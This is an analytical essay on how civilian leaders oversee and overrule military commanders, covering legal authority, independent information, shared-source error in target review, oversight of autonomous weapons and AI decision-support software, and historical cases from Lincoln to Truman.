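# Civilian override of military commanders and oversight of autonomous weapons

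## What it takes for civilians to overrule a commander

Civilian control of the military is the rule that political authorities rather than officers make the final decisions on the use of armed force. In a democracy those authorities are the head of government, the defence minister and the legislature, while courts and inspectors general examine some of what the armed forces do. The rule is hard to apply because officers plan and run the operations and usually know far more about them than the politicians they answer to.

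An override is a civilian decision that refuses, changes, halts or reverses what a commander proposes or has ordered. In a review, someone outside the chain of command that made a military decision examines it, before or after the forces carry it out. A review may lead to an override, or to a report that nobody acts on.

The power that lets a civilian government forbid a strike also lets it order one that its generals think unwise. In the American Civil War, Abraham Lincoln pressed General George McClellan to attack sooner than McClellan wanted. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, John F. Kennedy refused the air strikes that his Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended.

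Civilian control is easiest to judge when civilians and officers disagree, because when they agree, the outcome reveals little about who decided. *Principals with Agency* (2022), an article on American administrations and their officers, proposes checking whether the decision follows the civilians' preference when the two sides want different things. If it does not, the civilians are probably losing control. But that result is still ambiguous, because they may have chosen to accept military advice over their own first preference.

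### Who may overrule whom

Under the U.S. Code's *Combatant commands* provisions, the military chain of command runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense to the commander of a combatant command, unless the President directs otherwise. Combatant commands conduct operations with forces from several services; the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* gives Central Command as an example. The Army and the other military departments only organise, train and equip the forces.

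Two civilians rank above each operational commander. The commander sets the chain of command below them, organises the forces and employs them. A presidential order to spare a particular building has to pass through several levels of officers before it reaches a crew.

The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, is not in this chain of command. The President may route communications through the Chairman, and the Secretary may ask the Chairman to oversee the combatant commands, but under the U.S. Code that oversight gives the Chairman no command authority.

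Congress is also outside the chain of command, so it cannot call off an imminent raid. Its powers over money, statutes and appointments work slowly. In the autumn of 2026, for example, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the President could create it on his own authority, but he would have to notify Congress within 60 days, the Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander, and the special budget powers that Hegseth wants may require legislation. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon was still setting deadlines to firm up the plan in early December.

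Under the military deference doctrine, which *The Role of the Judiciary* summarises, American courts hearing certain constitutional challenges review military legislation more leniently than civilian laws. The doctrine applies to statutes rather than air strikes, but a lawsuit over a military operation would seldom finish before the operation did. Inspectors general, who investigate from inside government departments, can obtain files and question officers, though mostly after the event. They issue findings and recommendations but do not command anyone.

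### The four conditions

Civilians can effectively overrule a commander only if they have legal authority, independent information, enough time, and a channel that reaches the people or machines carrying out the action.

To overrule a commander, civilians need legal authority, which constitutions and statutes supply. For most overrides, this condition is easier to meet than the others. The President can cancel a combatant commander's plan, while the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff can only advise against it. Maurer (2025) opens an article on the law of civil-military relations with the rule that the law provides no appeal from the President's judgment and gives subordinate officers no right to review it. The rule has critics, and Maurer goes on to discuss a "duty to defy" within a limited safe-harbour statute.

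Independent information is evidence that reaches civilians by a route the commander under review does not control. Congress has the Government Accountability Office (GAO) for this purpose. In October 2026, the GAO published a review of ten military AI projects out of more than 300. Officials on six of the ten had identified risks in using their systems in the field, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the systems after deployment. Congress would have struggled to learn that from the Pentagon's announcements. The GAO itself was independent, but it got these answers by surveying officials who were building the systems, so much of its evidence was not independent.

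A civilian office can oversee a military command without having its own source of information. In the 1980s, Congress created a Special Operations Command and a civilian Pentagon office to oversee it, over the objections of Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger. The office then depended heavily on the special operators for information, as *Principals with Agency* recounts.

Time is scarcest in air and missile defence. Ships and bases have weapons that can select and fire on incoming missiles while an operator watches, ready to stop the weapon. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, exempts many of these systems from a special senior review when they defend against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack involves more missiles at once than people could handle one by one. No minister can consider each interception, so civilians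 have to decide in advance, through predelegation, which authorises commanders to act in stated circumstances without a further order.

Even civilians with the authority and knowledge to overrule a commander may be unable to communicate with the weapon. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that searches for a target and destroys itself in hitting it. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes it as able to operate where jamming cuts the radio link. If a minister learned an hour before a strike that such a drone was heading for the wrong town, the minister could not stop it unless a signal could reach it. One answer is to program the weapon before launch to stop under certain conditions. The Department of Defense requires that a weapon unable to finish an engagement within the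 time and area its commander intended either end the engagement or obtain further input from an operator. This helps when a weapon strays outside those limits, but not when civilian leaders change their minds while it is still within them.

### The commander knows more

A government employs officers because they can do things that ministers cannot. Political scientists describe this relationship with a model from economics, the principal-agent problem, in which a principal delegates work to an agent who comes to know more about it and may want something different. Feaver (2003), in *Armed servants*, applied the model to American civil-military relations and argued that officers' obedience depends on whether they expect civilians to catch and punish misbehaviour.

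Consider a hypothetical officer who expects a one-in-ten chance of being caught if he disobeys, and who weighs only the risk of punishment against the gain. He will comply only if the penalty is more than ten times the gain. Better monitoring lowers the penalty civilians need. Most officers also obey for other reasons, such as professional duty, so this is a worst case, but it explains why the right to give orders is much less effective when civilians cannot find out whether officers obeyed.

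*Principals with Agency* describes two advantages that officers, as agents, have over civilians. They can withhold or slant facts, which civilians have few ways to check. They can also narrow the options, because they judge which operations are possible. The second is harder to detect because it need not involve a false statement. A president who asks for a small raid and receives three plans, one a full invasion and another plainly hopeless, has little real choice. The officers may believe that the third plan is the only sound one, and they may be right.

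Technology that lets a president watch an operation on a screen may shift the contest with officers rather than settle it in the president's favour. Coletta and Feaver (2006), in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, expected that as monitoring improves and officers see their autonomy disappearing, more of the contest will move into tacit bargaining over how many resources the president will commit to a crisis. On that view, presidents and officers will argue less about how the officers carry out the job and more about what they must have before they start.

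How much an override depends on information is disputed. *Principals with Agency* found that presidents adopted the military's preference even when they had credible rival advice, which it attributes to the political damage of opposing the generals. Civilians therefore need independent information to make an informed override, but having it is not enough to ensure that they will.

### When the check reads the same file

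A reviewer's ability to catch wrong targets depends heavily on where their evidence comes from. Suppose a command proposes 1,000 targets, 50 of them wrong, and a reviewer with separate evidence, such as fresh imagery or a report from someone on the ground, catches 80% of the errors. Ten wrong targets would remain.

In the second case, the reviewer uses the same database as the planners. A clinic that was a barracks until the army left years ago is still listed there as a barracks, so the reviewer looks it up and approves the target. If this check catches only 10% of the errors, it removes 5 and leaves 45. In general, if planners propose N targets with an error rate e, and a check catches a share c of the errors, N × e × (1 − c) wrong targets remain on the list. The second reviewer may be just as careful as the first, but c is lower because of shared-source error, a mistake that a check cannot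 catch when it relies on the same data as the decision.

Adding more reviewers of the old database would help little, because a second reader will mostly find the same slips and contradictions as the first, leaving the number of errors close to 45. A second check that used separate evidence and again caught 80% of errors would cut the remaining 10 to 2.

A worse problem is that rejection rates can mislead the minister. If neither check ever rejects a sound target, the good check sends back 40 proposals in 1,000 and the bad one sends back 5. A minister who sees only those rates will conclude that the command with the bad check has better targeting.

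### Weapons that select and software that recommends

Software can now do work on both sides of that check. The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) divides military targeting into four phases: setting the goals, identifying targets and choosing the means of attack, executing the mission, and assessing the effects. In practice, the phases overlap and later ones lead back to earlier ones. Force is used in the third phase, but the decision to use it can originate in any of the first three.

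An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It works in the third phase and need not contain any AI; some classifications include landmines. A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets while a person formally approves the strike. Militaries use these systems across several phases. Some only flag a vehicle in a video feed or predict where a unit will move, while others propose what to hit.

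Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems differ in when a person could override them. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, it can fire before anyone knows of the mistake, which Blanchard and Bruun call a direct risk. The same mistake by a decision-support system does harm only if a person acts on it, so someone has a chance to refuse. But automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt, can reduce that person to what Blanchard and Bruun call a "passive approver". An approver who sees only the system's own display is also in the position of the reviewer with the old database.

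Whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous depends partly on how it is operated. The American firm Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can carry out a whole mission by itself, but Just Security reports that operators must still approve or abort each attack. Used this way, the drone is semi-autonomous under the Department of Defense's definition, which covers weapons meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Under a different operating rule, the same drone could be an autonomous weapon, and civilians who inspected only the drone might not notice.

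It is sometimes unclear whether a person or a weapon's software chose the target. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* cites a New York Times investigation which found that people had directed the drone to the station and that its software had then selected the specific object to hit, apparently propane tanks. Whether a person chose the target depends on whether "target" means the station or the specific object hit.

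### Speed, complexity and secrecy

Outsiders sometimes cannot reconstruct how a series of decisions led to a strike. This can have three causes, which need different remedies.

Review fails when there is too little time for it, even if every step is open and simple. If a command needs those 1,000 targets checked within a day, one reviewer working around the clock has 86 seconds for each. HCSS's *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note from a Dutch research institute, links the speed and scale of AI decision support to an older habit of turning judgments about civilian harm into numbers, such as a cut-off value for expected civilian deaths. It raises the concern that faster systems will make the risks of that habit worse. This is plausible, since a reviewer with 86 seconds can compare two numbers and do little else. More reviewers, a slower flow of targets, or limits that civilians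 set beforehand would help.

Complexity can hinder oversight even when the records are open and there is ample time, because nobody may be able to explain why the software ranked one house above another. In *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, Viveros Alvarez (2024) argues that this black-box problem makes it impossible for humans to understand the systems' decision-making properly. Even if that is true, a reviewer can do useful work by measuring how often the system errs on known cases and checking its proposals against other evidence. Both require someone to keep records after deployment, which is why the three "don't know" answers to the GAO matter. The Department of Defense requires that the technologies and data sources in these weapons be transparent to, auditable by and explainable by "relevant personnel", but it is far from clear that this includes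 members of Congress.

When secrecy is the obstacle, somebody understands the decision and could explain it, so the remedy is access to the information. Donald Rumsfeld, who served twice as Secretary of Defense, had little chance between his terms to learn about the counterterrorism forces that the military had begun building in secret in 1977. When he returned in 2001, he could read the closely held files. According to *Principals with Agency*, nearly all the information the administration then used to make choices about special operations came from the special operators.

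## War leaders who gathered their own information, 1861–1948

Some earlier war leaders had more sources than Rumsfeld did. They read telegrams meant for others, sent inspectors to the front or hired statisticians. They used what they learned to decide whether to overrule their commanders, and quite often chose not to.

### Lincoln, McClellan and Grant

General George McClellan, who took command of the Union's main eastern army in the summer of 1861, repeatedly told Washington that the enemy outnumbered him. In late June 1862, a few miles from Richmond, he put the reported Confederate strength at 200,000, more than twice as many men as Robert E. Lee had.

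Lincoln could check McClellan's count of his own men, though he had no reliable count of the Confederates. In April 1862 McClellan said he would have only 85,000 men. The War Department had added up McClellan's own returns and got 108,000, so Lincoln wrote to ask him to account for the other 23,000. In July Lincoln went to the army's camp on the James River and asked the corps commanders how many men they had and where the enemy was. Back in Washington, he worked out that some 160,000 men had joined the army and 86,500 remained. After allowing for casualties, he thought about 45,000 were alive but not with the army.

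These figures came from McClellan's army, so they were not strictly independent. Lincoln could use them to catch contradictions, but not to find out how many men Lee had. He had only hints of that. For example, when the Confederates withdrew from Centreville in March 1862, they left behind logs painted to look like cannon, in lines that McClellan had thought too strong to attack.

The military telegraph gave Lincoln more regular news of the war. Early in 1862 Edwin Stanton, the Secretary of War, moved its main office from McClellan's headquarters to rooms beside his own, a short walk from the White House. Lincoln went there almost daily to read the incoming messages, and he could question a distant general and have an answer within hours. He still saw only what the telegraph staff passed on. During a retreat that June, McClellan ended a telegram by accusing Stanton of having done his best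 to sacrifice the army. The telegraph supervisor, shocked, cut the accusation before delivering the message, and for some time Lincoln and Stanton dealt with McClellan without knowing he had made it.

After the battle of Antietam in September 1862, Lee retreated into Virginia and McClellan stayed north of the Potomac for more than a month. McClellan said that he could not feed his army at Winchester unless someone repaired the railway. Lincoln replied that Lee was feeding an army there, nearly twice as far from a working railway as McClellan's would be. He needed only a map and knowledge of what the enemy was doing to test his general's claim. On 5 November Lincoln ordered McClellan's removal. His replacement, Ambrose Burnside, attacked at Fredericksburg in December and lost more than 12,000 men killed, wounded or missing. Lincoln had seen through McClellan's excuses, but he could not learn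 from the telegrams which general would do better.

In the spring of 1863 Secretary of War Edwin Stanton sent Charles Dana, a former newspaper editor, to report on Ulysses S. Grant, whose critics were calling him a drunk and his campaign a failure. Officially, Dana was at Grant's headquarters near Vicksburg to look into the paying of the troops. Grant's staff guessed why he had come and decided to hide nothing from him. Dana sent Stanton frequent coded reports, mostly favourable, and Lincoln kept Grant, who took Vicksburg in July.

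That autumn Dana joined General William Rosecrans's army in Tennessee and reported that Rosecrans was failing. Dana's reports contributed to the general's removal, which Rosecrans's defenders thought unjust. Living at a general's headquarters may bias an inspector for or against him, and Lincoln had no second inspector there whose reports he could compare with Dana's.

### The convoy figures of 1917

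In early 1917 German submarines were sinking British merchant ships faster than shipyards could replace them. One remedy was the convoy, in which merchant ships sail together under naval escort. The Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, objected that a convoy would be a larger target and harder to defend, and that ships would be vulnerable while they gathered.

The Admiralty also believed that it had far too many ships to escort. Its planners counted 2,400 vessels a week, according to *Convoys in World War I* (some histories say 2,500), using customs statistics that included every arrival and departure, even the short trips of small coastal vessels. The Ministry of Shipping, a separate department, put the number of ships on ocean voyages at 140 a week, so the task was about a seventeenth of the size the Admiralty had supposed.

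This error came from a shared source. Commander Reginald Henderson, a junior officer on the Admiralty's staff, discovered the error by asking the other department. The more accurate figure then reached the War Cabinet, the small group of ministers directing the war.

The prime minister, David Lloyd George, later claimed that he had imposed convoys on the admirals by going to the Admiralty in person on 30 April 1917. Sir Edward Carson, then the minister in charge of the navy, called this "the biggest lie ever told", according to an article in Weapons and Warfare. The article gives much of the credit for convoys to Henderson and other junior officers, rather than to Lloyd George alone.

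The dates allow more than one reading. On 25 April the War Cabinet agreed that Lloyd George would visit the Admiralty. *26 April 1917* (Rickard, 2007) records that Admiral Alexander Duff, who was in charge of anti-submarine measures, recommended convoys the next day to Admiral John Jellicoe, the navy's professional head. Jellicoe accepted the recommendation on the 27th, three days before the visit. But on the day Duff made it, Jellicoe (1917) cabled a colleague in Washington that Britain had lost 55 ships in a week and that there was "no immediate remedy possible" except more patrol craft.

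Lloyd George's supporters infer that the coming visit hurried the admirals. The Admiralty's defenders reply that Duff and Jellicoe changed their minds because of April's losses and because the United States, which had just entered the war, could supply escorts. Both pressures came in the same month, so the case for either as decisive is weak. The evidence better supports a more modest claim, that by late April ministers no longer depended on the Admiralty's figures and the admirals could hardly have kept refusing convoys because of the number of ships.

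Escorts were in short supply even with the right figure. Naval History and Heritage Command's *British Admiralty Memorandum Concerning Convoys from New York and Ports Northward* (1917) contains a plan for an Atlantic convoy every four days. It required 14 escort vessels and 18 destroyers, and the British hoped to borrow the destroyers from the Americans. This was a large request, but the Admiralty could not have drafted such a plan for 2,400 ships a week.

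Worldwide, submarines sank 226 ships of more than 500 tons in April 1917 and 87 in September. In British home waters, they sank 257 of the 83,958 ships that sailed in convoy during the campaign, about 0.3%. Another 1,500 ships sank while sailing alone.

### Germany's submarine decision

German ministers had also received a naval forecast that winter, and some of them saw its flaws. On 22 December 1916 Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, chief of the naval staff, asked for an unrestricted campaign, in which submarines would sink merchant ships bound for Britain, including neutral ones, without warning. In *Unrestricted Submarine Warfare (December 22, 1916)*, Holtzendorff (1916) promised that Britain would sue for peace in five months.

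His main calculation started from the roughly 10.75 million tons of shipping that supplied Britain. He expected submarines to sink 600,000 tons a month, or 3 million in five months. He also expected fear to keep away two-fifths of the 3 million tons of neutral shipping, another 1.2 million. The total loss would be 4.2 million tons, or 39%, which he thought Britain could not endure. If the submarines kept to the existing restrictions, he expected them to sink 400,000 tons a month, which would cut the traffic by only about 18%.

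This could end the war only if the British responded badly. Holtzendorff argued that they lacked the officials and the discipline to ration food. He expected war with the United States but thought the Americans could send few ships or troops in time.

Karl Helfferich, the interior minister, had disputed this kind of reasoning for most of the year. The Spectator (1917) reported on a secret memorandum from February 1916 in which he called the navy's assumption unproved and warned that the campaign would probably bring America into the war. At a conference that August, he pointed out that Britain could move ships from general trade to its own supply. He added that Germany had fed itself in peacetime and carried a good part of the world's trade with only 5 million tons of shipping.

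The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, identified the other weak point when he told the same conference that warships accompanying the transports could break a submarine blockade. In October, more than six months before Jellicoe accepted a convoy system, he warned that an effective one would remove the whole basis of the navy's argument. These exchanges appear in *German Naval Policy, 1916‑1917*, a chapter of the British official history that draws on minutes and telegrams the Germans published after the war. Holtzendorff answered, "I am convinced ‑ I cannot adduce any proof", when civilians questioned his view of how neutral countries would react.

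Bethmann Hollweg delayed the submarine campaign several times in 1916. In June he told Admiral Reinhard Scheer, the fleet commander, that it would put "the fate of the German Empire in the hands of a U‑boat commander". But he could not forbid it, because under the German constitution only the Emperor could give the order, and the chancellor advised him alongside the generals and admirals. In August Bethmann Hollweg got his way largely because Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg, the new army chief, had no troops to spare if Denmark and the Netherlands joined the enemy. By December Germany had beaten Romania, which gave Hindenburg the troops he needed and removed his objection.

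The navy had also prepared its case well, recruiting bankers, industrialists and agricultural specialists to help write it. The historian Holger Herwig, quoted in the notes to another edition of Holtzendorff's memorandum, compares this group to a modern think tank. Nobody asked Albert Ballin, Germany's greatest shipping magnate, for his opinion. Bethmann Hollweg received the statistics too late to have experts examine them properly. He passed them to Helfferich, who replied on 9 January 1917, the day of the decision.

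By then the military leaders were discussing what to do about the chancellor rather than his objections. At a meeting on 8 January, Holtzendorff asked what would happen if Bethmann Hollweg refused to join them, and suggested that Hindenburg take his job. Hindenburg said he could not deal with parliament. The next day Bethmann Hollweg told the Emperor's conference that nobody could prove the campaign would succeed, but that if the military thought it essential, "I am not in a position to contradict them." He considered resigning but decided that it would only bring in a chancellor who favoured the campaign.

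Scheer wrote in his memoirs, which War Times Journal reproduces, that the chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, "acquiesced". Bethmann Hollweg went further in public, where he defended the campaign by quoting Hindenburg's assurance that Germany could accept all its consequences, according to a Reuter report in the National Library of New Zealand's newspaper collection.

The United States broke off relations on 3 February and entered the war in April. According to the notes to Holtzendorff's memorandum, the submarines sank about as much shipping as he had predicted, but Britain kept fighting. He had been wrong about what the sinkings would achieve, which was the part of his forecast that the civilians had questioned.

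Newbolt (1931), in *Naval Operations, Volume 5, April 1917 to November 1918*, compared this decision with the British one and concluded that a parliamentary government will always have more "thinking power" than a military autocracy. He was the official historian of the winning side, and British ministers had also let their admirals refuse convoys until the losses became disastrous. But his comparison does show the importance of authority. Helfferich's objections were about as good as the Ministry of Shipping's count, but in Berlin the military did not have to answer them. Lloyd George's government could dismiss its leading admiral, Jellicoe, and did so in December 1917.

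### Churchill's statisticians

When Winston Churchill became prime minister in May 1940, he already had his own statistical office, which he had set up at the Admiralty in 1939 under Frederick Lindemann, an Oxford physicist and old friend. Its small staff, mostly economists, took figures from the ministries and the armed services, checked whether they agreed, and summarized them in short notes and charts.

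Churchill used such details to judge how much risk he could take. In January 1941 he heard that an exercise had shown a German invasion force doing very well in England. Eliot Cohen, a historian of civil-military relations, told PBS NewsHour that Churchill demanded to know how many ships and aircraft the planners had given the Germans, what losses they had assumed and where the invaders got their fuel. The War Cabinet was about to decide whether to send tanks to North Africa or keep them at home, so a pessimistic assumption in the exercise could have changed where the army fought.

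From the autumn of 1940 Churchill also received decrypted German messages in their original form, while most ministers got summaries at best. But these messages could mislead him. In early 1941 decrypts showed that Berlin wanted General Erwin Rommel to stay on the defensive in Libya, but Rommel attacked anyway. In May a decrypted German report described Rommel's troops as exhausted, and Churchill used it to press General Archibald Wavell, the British commander in the Middle East, to attack before Wavell thought his tank forces were ready. The main attack failed in June, and Churchill replaced Wavell. The report was genuine, but it described only Rommel's difficulties, and Wavell was better placed to judge his own.

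The best-known success of Lindemann's office concerned night bombing. The Royal Air Force (RAF) judged its raids mainly by what returning crews said, and in 1941 it told the Cabinet that "a large proportion" of its bombs were hitting their targets, as War History Online's *Revealing the Ineffectiveness of Early British Night-Bombing Raids* recounts. By then some bombers carried cameras that took a picture when the bombs dropped. Lindemann asked David Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant in the War Cabinet secretariat, to assess 633 of these photographs, from about a hundred raids in June and July 1941. Butt worked out where each aircraft had been and compared this with the crew's claim.

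Only one in three of the aircraft recorded as attacking their target came within five miles of it, according to a passage that Back to Normandy quotes in its entry for 18 August 1941. War History Online gives one in five, which is probably the share of all the bombers sent out, since roughly a third of them never claimed to have attacked, and one-third of the remaining two-thirds is 22%. Among attacking aircraft, the share fell to one in ten over the Ruhr, Germany's heavily defended industrial region, and to one in fifteen on nights with a new moon.

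Five miles was a generous standard, because a circle of that radius covers 78 square miles, and around most German towns more than half of that would have been open country.

RAF commanders objected to the report because only a minority of bombers carried cameras and the weather that summer had been poor. These are fair criticisms of the exact figures, but they do not support the claim made to the Cabinet. Even if twice as many aircraft had come within five miles of their targets as Butt found, a third of the attacking aircraft would still have been farther away than that.

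Churchill sent the report to the head of the RAF, Charles Portal, called it a very serious paper and asked for his urgent attention. Churchill continued the bombing, which was then almost the only way Britain could strike Germany directly. The RAF worked on radio navigation, and in February 1942 the Air Ministry directed Bomber Command to attack the built-up areas of German cities, which its crews had a better chance of finding. Independent information had shown that the bombers could not hit factories at night, and the government responded by choosing larger targets with more civilians in them rather than by sending fewer bombers.

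Lindemann, by now Lord Cherwell, supported this policy with an estimate he gave Churchill on 30 March 1942. It was based on German raids on Birmingham, Hull and other British towns, where a ton of bombs had made 100 to 200 people homeless. He expected each British bomber to drop about 40 tons before it was lost, and factories to build some 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943. If half of their bombs fell on the built-up areas of 58 German towns, those 200,000 tons would make 20 to 40 million people homeless. About 22 million people lived in those towns, and Cherwell thought that losing their homes would break their morale.

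Cherwell's weakest assumption was that half the bombs would fall on built-up areas. Seven months earlier, his own assistant had found that only about one in five of the aircraft sent out came within five miles of the target. If a fifth of the bombs had fallen on houses, the same calculation would have given 8 to 16 million homeless, and even that would require counting every bomb within five miles as a hit on a built-up area. Cherwell could reply that navigation was improving and that a city is easier to find than a factory, but the RAF had not yet shown it could make the large improvement he assumed.

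Two other government scientists disputed the estimate at the time. Henry Tizard thought it five times too high and Patrick Blackett six times, according to the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow, who later took Tizard's side in print. Tizard also doubted that the factories would deliver so many bombers. Cherwell answered that he had only meant to show that bombing cities could do a great deal of damage. The bombing of cities continued, although the scientists who surveyed Hull and Birmingham found no collapse of morale in either town.

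In 1941 Cherwell checked the RAF's claims against photographs. In 1942 he made a claim himself, in support of a policy the RAF already wanted, and Churchill had no comparable office to check it. Tizard and Blackett could write objections, but neither had anything like Cherwell's access to the prime minister.

### Clemenceau and Ben-Gurion

Georges Clemenceau, who became premier of France in November 1917, spent much of his time visiting the front. Of his two leading generals, Ferdinand Foch favoured attack and wanted to hold ground firmly, while Philippe Pétain wanted a thinly held front line with the main defence behind it, out of reach of the first German bombardment. On his visits, Clemenceau could see for himself how local commanders were arranging their troops. The visits did not prevent a German breakthrough in May 1918 on the Aisne, where General Denis Duchêne had crowded his men forward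 against Pétain's instructions. Clemenceau removed Duchêne, but he defended Foch and Pétain in parliament against deputies who wanted them punished.

David Ben-Gurion took charge of defence for the Jewish Agency, the leadership of the Jewish community in Palestine, at the end of 1946. In the spring of 1947, before the war began and Israel was founded, he spent several weeks questioning officers of the Haganah, the community's underground militia, and examining its records of men and weapons. Many of its commanders were preparing to fight Palestinian Arab irregulars, but Ben-Gurion expected the armies of the neighbouring states to invade. He found that the Haganah had about 10,000 rifles but no artillery, tanks or combat aircraft. He pushed for heavy weapons and for officers with British army experience, against the wishes of many Haganah veterans.

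Ben-Gurion had been right about the kind of war that was coming, and the preparations helped Israel survive the invasion in May 1948. That same month he insisted on an early attack at Latrun, on the road to Jerusalem, although Yigael Yadin, his chief of operations, said the troops were not ready. Yadin was right about what one new brigade could do in its first days, and the attack failed with heavy losses.

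### The unequal dialogue

In *Supreme Command* (2002), Cohen studies Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and Ben-Gurion. He argues against the view, established mainly by the political scientist Samuel Huntington, that civilians should set a war's goals and leave its conduct to professional officers. Cohen calls his alternative the "unequal dialogue". As the Claremont Review of Books describes it, civilians and officers argue bluntly throughout the war about anything that matters, including tactics and equipment, and everyone understands that the civilian has the final word.

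Cohen argues that civilians need to go into such detail because small military choices can have large political effects and because officers often disagree among themselves. He told PBS NewsHour about a dispute inside the RAF over dropping strips of foil to confuse German radar. The bomber commanders wanted to use the foil because it would save their crews. The officers defending Britain feared that the Germans would copy the technique in raids on British cities. Churchill had to decide, because the RAF could not settle on technical grounds whose losses mattered more.

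The Globalist's *The Pentagon's House Philosopher* (2002) attacked Cohen's book as selective history written to help civilians at the Pentagon overrule generals who were wary of invading Iraq. It accused him of recommending that civilians micromanage tactics. The charge is unfair, since he thinks it is nearly always folly for a politician to try to dictate military action, and he stresses that his four leaders kept and promoted officers who disagreed with them. But a defence secretary who wanted to push generals aside could still have found the book useful.

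The criticism of how the cases were selected is more serious. A study of four leaders who questioned their generals and won cannot show that the questioning helped them win. It would also need to include leaders who questioned their generals and lost, and leaders who left decisions to their generals and won. The Globalist cites Woodrow Wilson and Franklin Roosevelt as presidents who chose good generals and gave them a free hand. Wilson fits fairly well, but Roosevelt is a poor example because in July 1942 he overruled his military chiefs, who wanted to concentrate on invading France, and ordered landings in North Africa.

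The Globalist also lists Churchill's mistakes, among them sending troops from North Africa to Greece in 1941, which weakened the British just before Rommel attacked. It says Churchill did this against his commanders' pleas. But Wavell had endorsed the expedition by the time it sailed, so it is a poor example of a civilian overruling good advice. The two men may instead have persuaded each other. Churchill's pressure on Wavell to attack that summer and Ben-Gurion's order at Latrun are stronger evidence against Cohen, because in both cases the civilian questioned the commander, overruled him and was wrong.

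Bethmann Hollweg is the obvious example of a leader who asked good questions and lost. Cohen could fairly reply that the chancellor never had the final word, so the dialogue was unequal in the military's favor.

A PBS interviewer suggested to Cohen that he had been able to hand-pick great statesmen. Cohen answered that Lincoln's common sense impressed him most, and that even an average politician could apply it by asking what the country was trying to do and how. His own attempt to extend the theory to the Iraq war went badly. In an afterword of September 2003, he wrote that the war's planning had followed the unequal dialogue and that Donald Rumsfeld had "won his war". Two years later he admitted that he had not imagined that civilian and military leaders would treat the occupation as less important than the invasion. The Claremont Review of Books observes that, under the model, a president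 or defence secretary should ask about exactly that. Rumsfeld had asked his generals many questions, but mostly about how few troops they needed to reach Baghdad.

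## Presidents against their commanders in Korea and Cuba, 1950–1962

Unlike Bethmann Hollweg, Harry Truman had the final word, but in the autumn of 1950 he did not use that authority to ask hard questions. General Douglas MacArthur commanded the United Nations forces defending South Korea against an invasion by the communist North. On 15 September he landed troops at Inchon, far behind the North Korean lines, and the invaders fell back in disorder. General Lawton Collins, the head of the Army, later recalled that after Inchon the Joint Chiefs of Staff hesitated to question MacArthur even over plans they should have challenged.

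### A question at Wake Island

On 15 October 1950 Truman met MacArthur at Wake Island. UN troops had crossed the 38th parallel, the prewar border, and were advancing through North Korea towards China. General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, compiled notes kept by Truman's party into *Substance of Statements Made at Wake Island Conference on 15 October 1950* (Bradley, 1950). In that record, Truman asked about the chances of Chinese or Soviet interference, and MacArthur answered, "Very little." MacArthur said that China had 300,000 men in Manchuria but could get only 50,000 to 60,000 across the Yalu, the border river, and that there would be a great slaughter if they tried to reach Pyongyang. He then explained why Soviet aircraft could not help them much, and the next question was about war criminals.

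Pearlman (2006), in *Truman and MacArthur*, describes the conference as mainly a chance for the president to pose with a victorious general three weeks before congressional elections. Dean Rusk of the State Department suggested that China might intervene. Truman passed him a note saying that he wanted to leave before he got into trouble. Six weeks later, with the Chinese attacking, someone on Truman's side wrote a new account of the meeting. In that account, Teaching American History's *Memorandum Regarding October 15 Meeting with MacArthur*, MacArthur had assured Truman that the Chinese "would not attack". MacArthur had actually given an estimate, though a very confident one.

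Pearlman thinks that Truman should have asked the CIA and the State Department instead, but this would not have helped much. According to a secret study the CIA later made of its own record (CIA, 1955), three days before the Wake Island meeting it had sent Truman an estimate, agreed by all the intelligence agencies, that full-scale Chinese intervention was "not probable in 1950" unless the Soviet Union had decided on global war. In early September, its analysts had reported some 400,000 Chinese troops near the Korean border or moving towards it, but they believed that Moscow would make Beijing's decision and did not want a world war.

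*Two Strategic Intelligence Mistakes in Korea, 1950* (Rose, 2001) recounts how a Chinese general told the Indian ambassador that China would never let American forces reach its territory, and how Indian and British diplomats passed the warning to Washington. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said publicly that Chinese intervention would be "sheer madness". On 13 October the Chinese leadership decided to enter the war even without Soviet military support, a decision the CIA's analysts had ruled out. Rose dates the Chinese armies' crossing of the Yalu to 13 and 14 October, though most histories put the main crossing on the 19th.

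Patton (2002), who had worked on the subject until 1952, objected in *A Personal Perspective* that Rose had been unfair to the analysts, including those who reached the wrong conclusions. But the CIA's own study supports Rose on the main point, which is that the agency recognized China's ability to intervene but often misread the signs that it intended to.

MacArthur and the CIA both concluded that China was unlikely to intervene, MacArthur because he thought the Chinese too weak to fight Americans and the CIA because its analysts thought the Soviets too cautious to let them. A president who compared the two assessments would have taken their agreement as confirmation, although each relied on an untested assumption.

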